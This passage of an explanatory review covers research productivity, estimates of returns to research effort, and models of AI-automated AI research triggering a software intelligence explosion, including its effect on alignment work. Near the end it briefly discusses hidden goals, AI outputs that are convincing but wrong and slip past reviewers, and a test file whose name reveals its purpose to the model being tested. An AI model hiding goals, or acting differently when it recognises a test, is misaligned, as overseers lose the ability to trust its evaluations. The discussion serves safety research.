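| TFP, United States, 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | −1.5 | 5.7 times as much |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| TFP in American farming, 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | −0.6 | 3 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009, first spending measure | −8.9% | 6.4 | −5.4 | 84 times |
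| Corn yields, second spending measure | −5.2% | 3.8 | −2.8 | 14 times |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009, first spending measure | −2.4% | 1.8 | −0.8 | 3.5 times |
| Cotton yields, second spending measure | +2.3% | −1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 times |
| Sales of listed companies, over three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 | 0 | 2 times |

Research productivity falls faster each year in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though β for chips is less than a tenth as large, because chip researchers move along the curve much faster. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so quickly because the industry expanded its research so much.

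The two rows for cotton show that some of these estimates are fragile. Depending on which research spending is counted, ideas for better cotton are either getting harder to find or getting easier so fast that growth should explode. Crop yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so a small error in the spending record can change β a lot. The estimate for chips is much more robust, at least as a description of chips, because it draws on more than 21 doublings.

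Cunningham and colleagues cite this research as evidence that m is well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. That is right for agriculture, however one interprets the evidence on cotton. For chips, m is 0.8, which is not far below 1, and a smaller λ would bring it closer. If λ were one half, β would be about 0.1 and m about 0.9.

Bloom and colleagues have reasons for setting λ at 1. They measure effort in money, so when an industry starts hiring less talented people at lower wages, those people already count for less. Duplication may also be a bigger problem when an industry doubles its workforce in one year than over twenty. And even if they halved the growth of effort, which they consider an extreme adjustment, research productivity would still fall. These reasons support their claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but they don't show how much a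 sudden increase in effort would achieve.

### Harder by which measure?

Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviews the debate that followed. He finds that the two sides mostly agree about the data but disagree about whether steady progress means steady percentage gains or steady absolute gains.

His example is American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, spending on agricultural research stayed roughly constant, while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That was a gain of 1.5 percent a year at the start and 1 percent at the end. By the standard of Bloom and colleagues, ideas got harder to find, because the same effort produced a falling growth rate. Their critics reply that the same effort produced the same amount of extra corn, so nothing got harder. (Clancy warns that the real calculations are less tidy. The corn estimates in the table use only research aimed at improving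 corn yields.)

Bloom and colleagues ask whether the feedback exponent m is below 1, while their critics ask whether it is below 0. In the corn example, m is 0, which is below 1 but not below 0. Bloom and colleagues concede much of this point, saying that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

For chips, switching to absolute gains reverses the conclusion. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling at the end added about 3 million times as many transistors as a doubling at the start. Effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort added about 160,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the start.

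For the economy as a whole, however, research looks less productive by either standard. With Philippon's steady yearly gains and a 23-fold rise in effort, the gain per unit of effort has fallen about 23-fold. The same is true of new drugs, measured by the number that American regulators approved each year instead of by a percentage change. Research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, and approvals per unit of effort fell 5-fold.

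Critics have also overlooked what Bloom and colleagues mean by a constant amount of research. Suppose, as Clancy does, that an industry spent $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earned $80,000, all adjusted for inflation. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money was spent on equipment, the industry employed 500 actual scientists in both years, but those in 2000 had four times as much equipment.

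Measuring research effort in people instead of dollars can turn additive progress into linear feedback. Suppose that every million dollars of research adds the same amount to A, whatever the level of A. Progress is then additive, and m is 0 when effort is measured in dollars. If output grows in proportion to A, and the country always spends 2 percent of output on research, then research spending and the rate of progress also grow in proportion to A, so A grows exponentially. But if wages rise in proportion to A too, the number of researchers that the spending could hire stays constant. When effort is measured by that number, m is 1, because the rate of progress rises in proportion to A while effort stays the same.

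Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages for this reason. Without that step, research productivity would appear to fall even in an economy where a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever.

Other objections concern how they measure A. Kressel, whose essay appears in the same volume as Clancy's, agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder, but says that much chip research now has other goals, such as energy efficiency. Guzey and Rischel argued in 2021 that technology advances mainly through new categories of invention, such as the automobile, so measuring improvements to existing products, such as faster horses, misses most progress.

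The medical evidence partly addresses this last objection. Antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy are different technologies, but all of them can add years of life, so a measure based on survival includes the gains from switching from one to the next. Bloom and colleagues find that saving a year of life also takes more and more research. They get similar results using company sales and market value. Any kind of invention can raise these measures, but so can factors unrelated to research.

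Clancy concludes that, with few exceptions, steady percentage gains have needed growing effort. He is less sure why. The remaining problems may be harder, or the institutions that support research may have got worse, with companies withdrawing from basic science and universities rewarding citations too much. An estimate of β from past data includes both effects. If weaker institutions are part of the cause, improving them could lower β even if the problems stay the same.

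### When each advance costs more than the last

Even if every advance improves A by the same percentage, whether A grows exponentially depends on how much effort each advance takes.

Suppose a field's A starts at 100, its research effort stays constant, and every advance multiplies A by 1.1. The first advance takes a year. Each later advance takes 10 percent more work than the one before, and therefore 10 percent more time. The second takes 1.1 years, the third 1.21 and the tenth about 2.4.

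| Advances made | Years since the start | A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 110 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 121 |
| 3 | 3.31 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 15.9 | 259 |
| 25 | 98.3 | 1,083 |

In every row, A equals 100 plus 10 for each year elapsed. Each gain is 10 percent larger than the last, but the wait for it is also 10 percent longer, so A rises in a straight line. After n advances, the waits add up to t = 10 × (1.1^n − 1) years. Since A is 100 × 1.1^n, A = 100 + 10t.

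Someone who looked only at the size of each advance would see a constant 10 percent and might conclude that the field was growing exponentially, even though A over time follows Philippon's straight line.

If each advance instead takes 5 percent longer than the last, the gains grow faster than the waits. The waits for n advances add up to t = 20 × (1.05^n − 1), so A is 100 × (1 + t/20)^1.95, where the exponent is the logarithm of 1.1 divided by the logarithm of 1.05. In the long run, A grows roughly as time to the power 1.95, slightly slower than quadratically.

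The same method gives β for any rate at which costs rise. β is the logarithm of the cost factor divided by the logarithm of the improvement factor. The table below applies this to five cases, with A read off a smooth curve through the advances. When λ is 1, the exponent on time is 1/β, which also equals r.

| Each advance takes | β | m | A after 10 years | A after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
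| 5 percent less effort than the last | −0.54 | 1.54 | 363 | No value: the curve becomes vertical at year 20 |
| The same effort | 0 | 1 | 259 | About 11,700 |
| 5 percent more | 0.51 | 0.49 | 221 | About 1,160 |
| 10 percent more | 1 | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| 15 percent more | 1.47 | −0.47 | 187 | 430 |

The cases are hard to tell apart after ten years, but after fifty, a 5 percent difference in how fast the required effort rises can change A tenfold. Only the second row is exponential. A field in any of the rows below it could still grow exponentially if its actual effort rose as fast as the required effort, which is how the chip industry kept up Moore's law. Had the industry kept its research effort at the 1971 level, with λ at 1 and each doubling still requiring about 14 percent more effort than the last, chips would have improved about a thousandfold by 2014 (about ten doublings) instead of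 3 million-fold (twenty-one).

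## When AI does the research

The chip industry kept up Moore's law by paying for more and more researchers. A field in which AI systems do the research might gain researchers through its own results. If better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI system, the same computers can run twice as many copies, and all of them can work on the next improvement.

### Research effort that grows with A

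Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put this idea into Jones's equation. They assume that AI systems do all of the research, and they use A for the quality of AI software. Research effort is then proportional to the amount of computing hardware, H, times A. With units that make the two sides equal, R = H × A, and the equation becomes:

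rate of progress = δ × H^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

When a fixed number of people do the research, the exponent on A is 1 − β. AI labour adds λ to this exponent, because the size of the workforce then depends on A. If the hardware stays the same, H^λ is constant, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β).

When λ equals β, r (the returns to research effort) equals 1, feedback is linear, and that growth rate is constant. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and if r is below 1, it falls, although A still increases. Researchers call the accelerating case a "software intelligence explosion" because it needs no new hardware.

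This condition is easier to meet than Romer's. A constant number of human researchers can sustain exponential growth only if β is 0, whereas AI researchers can do it with β at 1, as long as λ is also 1. With β at 1, a fixed human workforce would advance a field linearly. So even if Philippon is right that past growth was additive, AI research could still grow exponentially once AI systems took it over.

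AI labour would not have this effect in every field. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1 in their main estimate, or 2.5 if they assume faster wage growth. If λ is 1, r is only 0.3 to 0.4, so yearly gains would shrink even if the workforce grew in proportion to A.

The speed of progress also depends on the initial size of the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a day's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

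Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today. Replacing thousands with millions could immediately speed up research a great deal, even if r is below 1. The value of r determines whether progress then gets faster still or slows down again.

### When the work and the workforce both grow

In the earlier example, A starts at 100, every advance multiplies A by 1.1, and the first advance takes a year. If each advance needs 10 percent more work than the last and the workforce never changes, A rises in a straight line. If the workforce instead grows in proportion to A, with λ at 1, each advance adds 10 percent to the workforce, which exactly covers the extra work. Every advance then takes a year, and A grows exponentially.

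If each advance needs only 5 percent more work than the last, the workforce grows faster than the work. The second advance takes about eleven and a half months, and each later one takes about 4.5 percent less time than the one before. These times add up to 22 years, even for an infinite number of advances, so the curve turns vertical at that point. If each advance needs 15 percent more work, each takes about 4.5 percent longer than the last.

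| Extra work for each advance | r | Time for each advance, compared with the last | A after 20 years, fixed workforce | A after 20 years, workforce growing with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.95 | 4.5 percent shorter | 387 | About 13,600 |
| 10 percent | 1 | The same | 300 | 673 |
| 15 percent | 0.68 | 4.5 percent longer | 257 | 400 |

Even in the bottom row, where growth slows down, A ends up well above the level that a fixed workforce would reach.

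In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) make the same comparison using doublings. Progress speeds up if each doubling of A takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce has also doubled. They also show that progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They guess, very roughly, that this is similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from better and more plentiful hardware.

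With r at 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. They can't keep getting shorter forever, since there must be some limit to what a fixed set of computers can do, and r has to fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is, but Eth and Davidson see no reason for it to lie just above human ability.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet seen AI systems run a whole research field, so researchers estimate r from fields that people run. On a steady path, A grows r times as fast as research effort, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson report that the typical algorithm for large datasets became 28 percent more efficient each year over several decades. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which would make r about 4. They put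 little trust in this figure because they can only guess how many of those programmers were improving algorithms.

Eth and Davidson rely more on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They adjust such figures upwards because the estimates count only gains in training efficiency. Improvements that developers make after training might double r, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4.

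They lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past software progress may have depended on hardware growth. The adjustments in both directions are judgements, and they are large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for three subfields of AI research in 2025. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide, and only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The table lists some of these figures alongside a newer estimate from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026).

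| What improves | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software, while hardware grows | Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 |
| AI software, with hardware fixed | Eth and Davidson | None given | 0.5–2 |
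| Cost of running AI at a given level of performance | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The rows are not independent. Several draw on Epoch's researchers and data, and Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. The measure of effort is weak too. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a subfield. A narrow definition of the subfield leaves out people in neighbouring areas whose work contributed, while a broad one includes people whose work didn't.

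Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. The averages for the three subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

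But a λ of 1.40 is odd. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when it should make progress less than twice as fast because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In Tadepalli's model, λ cannot exceed 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no acceleration.

It's probably fairer to lower both parameters and keep their ratio, r, at its estimated value of about 1.39, since long-run trends constrain the ratio better than either parameter alone. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up in about 23 months instead of 17. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but the timing also depends on λ.

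The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from a much larger workforce. On the other hand, it doesn't account for limits on data and computing power. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such equations on fields that grow by a few percent a year, and that the equations may not hold at the speeds considered here.

### Adding up the feedback loops

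AI systems don't do all AI research yet. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for a condition that also applies to partly automated research.

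Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total elasticity of progress with respect to A is above 1. Multiplying the elasticities along each route from A to the rate of progress, then adding the products, gives this total.

Existing algorithms affect research progress in two ways. They directly make new algorithms easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI systems, which speed up research. Suppose a 1 percent rise in A directly makes progress 0.4 percent faster. It also raises AI capabilities by 2 percent, and each percent of capabilities makes progress 0.25 percent faster. The total effect is 0.4 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.9 percent. Progress therefore rises by a smaller percentage than A does, so A's growth rate falls. If each percent of capabilities made progress 0.35 percent faster, the total would be 1.1 percent, and A's growth rate would rise.

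The equation for fully automated research is a special case. The direct route contributes 1 − β and the route through AI labour contributes λ. Their sum is greater than 1 when r is greater than 1.

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their data, doubling A adds about 4.5 points to the index. They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must then at least double research productivity, which is about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously.

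They compare this threshold with the change in engineers' productivity between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain.

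Even the 9 percent is probably too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also needs computing power as well as labour, so a fourfold gain in engineers' output should raise research output by less than four times.

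The threshold is just as uncertain. Recent estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. If research effort triples each year, the threshold is about 18 percent per point under the lower estimate and about 7 percent under the higher one, which a gain of 9 percent would exceed.

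An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If one of the fourfold gain's two doublings came with the last four points, each of those points brought a gain of about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They conclude that feedback isn't strong enough yet but may be soon.

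It could also be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process more efficient can reduce the total computing power needed by no more than half. Progress would be quick at first, then stall until AI systems learned to improve the other process too.

All of these thresholds assume that hardware stays fixed. In practice, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if software feedback alone were too weak to sustain it.

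### Many weak researchers and one strong one

If research effort is a single quantity, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than he does.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result, so falling behind on some of them holds back the whole. AI systems can improve in two ways. Their capability is the share of tasks that they can do at all. Their efficiency is how much work they get done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. (Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.)

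If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise output to only about six times what the human researchers could produce alone. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks, so each task gets less. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both capability and efficiency improve quickly enough, and in the long run the slower of the two determines the growth rate.

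Each condition requires its own version of r to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. On average, AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half of the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli then estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting capability returns are 3.45.

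To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. The middle 95 percent of results ranged from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, and only capability returns were above 1 in another 37 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

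The largest unknown is how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates from Tadepalli's four sources range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The 3.2-fold estimate measures the cost of running models most directly, but it comes from a small set of models over a short period.

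The capability estimate has a wider margin, but it is also weakly supported. It depends on how common very long tasks are, which Tadepalli infers from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks over one hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. So would assuming that strength in one research task can't make up at all for weakness in another. Making both changes would lower them to about 0.5. Nobody has measured how far research tasks can make up for one another, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of automation in the whole economy.

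Tadepalli's result and that of Cunningham and colleagues can both be right, though Tadepalli's may look more favourable to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has sped up research enough so far. Tadepalli asks whether current rates of improvement, if they continued, would eventually produce acceleration, possibly far in the future. Tadepalli's model also leaves out two possibilities that would favour acceleration. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, and AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as an efficiency gain.

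### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a new training method usually requires training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a released model. Millions of AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results. The estimates of r come from years in which hardware grew quickly, and Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments.

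How serious this is depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer tests. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure that by looking at how the mix of researchers and computing changed with their relative prices. They found that labour could easily replace computing when they counted all research computing, but couldn't replace it at all when they counted only experiments on the scale of the largest models.

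Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 percent as much computing power as the company's largest training run. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for both the experiment and the training run, but the company uses what it saves on the training run to train a more capable model. Useful experiments then have to be more ambitious too, so the company can still run only the same number of them each year on the same computers.

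If progress strictly depends on that number, research effort no longer grows with A, and the exponent drops from 1 + λ − β back to 1 − β. With the averages Chan and colleagues use, it drops from 1.39 to −0.01. A field on course for a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half would instead advance at an almost constant rate.

Eth and Davidson reply that experiments need not grow with the largest models. If better algorithms made it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If AI systems did the research and had plenty of time, they could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and analyse the results in more depth. They could also concentrate on methods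 that need little computing power, such as better prompts.

These replies make a standstill unlikely, but they don't show that r would stay above 1. Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which new design will work best there. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big models and fairly small ones in small models, so small experiments could easily have undervalued it. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else.

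Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging reading of this evidence. Developers had more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. With fixed hardware, they might look for other methods and find them.

Better data could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

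### Why alignment research may behave differently

All these estimates concern how capable AI systems are or how cheaply developers can build and run them. None measures r for alignment research, and there are reasons to expect a different value there.

In capabilities research, the product of the research also does the research. Alignment research has no such direct loop. A better test for hidden goals might persuade a company to trust its AI researchers with more work, but it doesn't let the company run more of them. If S is the level that alignment research has reached, and AI systems do all of the work, the equation becomes:

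rate of progress in S = δ × (H × A)^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here H is the hardware a company sets aside for alignment research, and δ, λ and β have their own values for that field. The workforce still grows with A, but it doesn't depend on S. If A grows exponentially, S eventually grows λ/β times as fast. If λ/β is one half, S doubles once for every two doublings of A. Rapid progress in capabilities would therefore also speed up alignment research, but alignment could still fall further behind.

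AI systems might also improve much more at capabilities research than at alignment research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Algorithmic progress can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities improve. They expect acceleration to come first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Alignment results are harder to judge, so much alignment research may depend on broad capabilities.

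A higher A may also create more alignment work. Chan and colleagues note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. But they also mention a 2026 experiment in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. The estimates for capabilities will apply better to alignment research the more it consists of problems with clear scores.

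## Whether human and AI work on alignment add or multiply

People and AI systems will probably share alignment research for some time, and progress will depend on how their efforts combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel described two ways they might combine in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. He was responding to the claim, which he sometimes heard, that most of the AI safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time", shortly before AI becomes dangerously powerful, and that today's work is marginal.

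He thinks the remark rests on an additive model, in which human and AI contributions only have to add up to a fixed amount of research. In that model, if AI will soon do most of the research, the human contribution hardly matters. He suspects that many campaigners for a pause in AI development assume something similar. Most of them admit that a pause can't last forever, so unless they expect a very long one, they must expect research to go faster later.

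In his multiplicative model, human work still matters because AI achieves more when the people who direct and judge its work understand the subject better.

Suppose human input is 1 and AI input is 50. The sum is 51 and the product is 50, so the two models initially give almost the same amount of research. If better understanding raises human input by 10 percent, the sum rises to 51.1, a gain of about 0.2 percent, while the product rises to 55, a gain of 10 percent. If AI input then grows tenfold, the same improvement adds only 0.02 percent to the sum but still adds 10 percent to the product.

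With human input at 1, the total in both models also rises about tenfold when AI input rises tenfold. We therefore can't determine which model is right by watching research speed up as AI improves. Someone would have to compare people who understand the subject well with people who don't, with both groups using the same AI.

### How many researchers an AI system could replace

The best argument that human and AI work add is the amount of labour AI could supply. Lukas Finnveden estimated that amount in 2023, using calculations from his post *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*. His figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

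He starts with the world's AI chips in early 2023, which could do about 4 × 10^21 calculations a second. A developer who ran a quarter of them for a year at half their top speed could train a model with about 11 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. This assumes the recipe that developers then thought most efficient, under which the model would train on 7 to 8 million tokens of text a second. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the same chips could afterwards generate about 23 million tokens a second.

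To convert tokens into researchers, Finnveden supposes that 100 tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's time, a number he says he more or less made up. At that rate, the chips match the output of 230,000 researchers working at once. Since the chips run day and night and people work about eight hours a day, that is equivalent to about 690,000 full-time researchers.

The AI researchers would also be fast. Finnveden assumes that the 100 tokens come from ten streams of ten, and that each stream runs at 50 tokens a second. That is five times human speed, or fifteen times if we count the nights, so the AI researchers would each do fifteen months of research in a month. He states the result as 15,000 researchers working for fifteen months. His assumptions imply about 46,000 researchers, because he counts the nights when he calculates the speed but leaves them out of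 the total work.

Now suppose that 300 people work on alignment for the five years before such a system arrives. They do 1,500 years of research between them, which the AI workforce would match in about 19 hours. If contributions add, their work would bring the solution forward by less than a day.

A later review of the post advises readers to discount the exact figures, because they are based on the model designs and scaling trends of 2023. More recent figures imply a larger AI workforce. Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI works out to about 116 million tokens a second, five times what Finnveden expected from a quarter of the world's chips. Chan and colleagues also assume that a day's research takes about a sixth as many tokens as Finnveden's rate implies.

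These headcounts assume that the contributions of AI labour at least add up, which they may not. *Does AI speed up research?* compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour. Running an agent twice doesn't produce two weeks' worth, because the remaining improvements are still too hard for it to find.

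More labour also doesn't remove the need for experiments. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies suggested that a shortage of computing power would probably hold back progress even if digital copies raised research labour 900-fold.

Both objections lower the value of AI labour without raising the value of human understanding. Even if Finnveden's estimate were a hundred times too high, the AI workforce would match the five years of human work in under three months.

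But the sum holds only if people can keep up with what the AI produces. Finnveden suggested that they could, because early AI researchers would be numerous rather than brilliant, and a single token they wrote would rarely contain a leap that a person couldn't have made. He has since acknowledged that newer reasoning models may weaken this argument, because developers seem to train them on the final result of a long chain of thought instead of on each step.

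He also warned that if alignment methods depend on human supervision, progress could slow dramatically, because supervisors are few and take a long time. He imagined AI researchers inventing new programming languages and writing huge programs in them, while a human has to decide whether a line creates a security hole.

### Judging research that one doesn't understand

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case that human judgement will limit the value of research done by AI. They set aside deliberate sabotage by AI systems and worry about work that looks honest and convinces everyone but is wrong.

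They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can check and agree on the result of a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but not on the result of a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies. People are reliable at some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement is systematically flawed at others. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

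Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks because developers can't safely put a powerful AI system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. Instead, they test its honesty in artificial situations, look for warning signs inside the model, or experiment on weaker models. Then someone has to judge how much the results reveal about the real danger.

Physicists eventually dropped the aether because experiments contradicted it. Most fields correct mistakes this way, but in alignment, people could wrongly judge a system safe and release it before anyone finds the mistake.

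AI could make such mistakes harder to catch. A system trained on human approval learns to avoid the errors that people notice, so the errors that remain tend to be ones they miss. Reviewers also won't think to look for some kinds of error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

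More AI effort does not fix this. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results, of which 600 are sound. A reviewer accepts 90 percent of the sound results and half of the faulty ones, so 27 percent of the accepted results are wrong (200 of 740). If the systems produced 10,000 results instead, the share would still be 27 percent. It would fall to 7 percent if the reviewer accepted only a tenth of the faulty results. If the reviewer hurried because of the volume and accepted 70 percent of the faulty results, it would rise to 34 percent.

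Even if we judge each result correctly, we can also go wrong when we combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system has no hidden goals. Suppose we start with a 50 percent chance of hidden goals, and each paper's result is twice as likely if there are none. If the papers are independent, the chance of hidden goals falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption, they might provide no more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the chance at 33 percent. A large AI workforce could produce many such papers, and because the AIs share the same training, their errors are likely to be related.

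Choosing the right question can also be difficult, as well as checking the answers. A commenter on the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. Engineers had been asking whether the automation met the specification. It took outside researchers who studied human behaviour to show that this was the wrong question, because pilots could lose track of what the automation was doing.

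Economists expect AI to leave some judgement to people in other sciences too. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat human judgement as indispensable for finding the explanation that best fits the evidence and for weighing trade-offs, particularly where data are scarce. This description fits alignment research better than, say, protein biology.

All this supports Gietelink Oldenziel's claim that understanding makes AI more useful, but it also suggests that a simple product, in which more AI effort always helps, is too optimistic. If reviewers can't tell good work from bad, more AI effort may only make them more confident in a wrong conclusion. A commenter on his post calls language models a "competence multiplier" where "some competence values are negative". The commenter gets useful answers only on subjects they already almost understand, because several convincing wrong answers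 usually come before the right one.

### One formula for sums, products and bottlenecks

A sum and a product are only two of the possibilities. Economists often use a formula that covers both and everything in between, which *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) credits to Kenneth Arrow, Robert Solow and two colleagues. With equal weights on human effort P and AI effort C, total research effort is:

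R = [½ × P^θ + ½ × C^θ]^(1/θ)

θ (theta) determines how well one input can replace the other. When θ is 1, R is the ordinary average, (P + C)/2. As θ approaches 0, R approaches the square root of P × C. When θ is −1, R is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller input. As θ falls towards minus infinity, R approaches the smaller input, so the scarcer input becomes a strict bottleneck.

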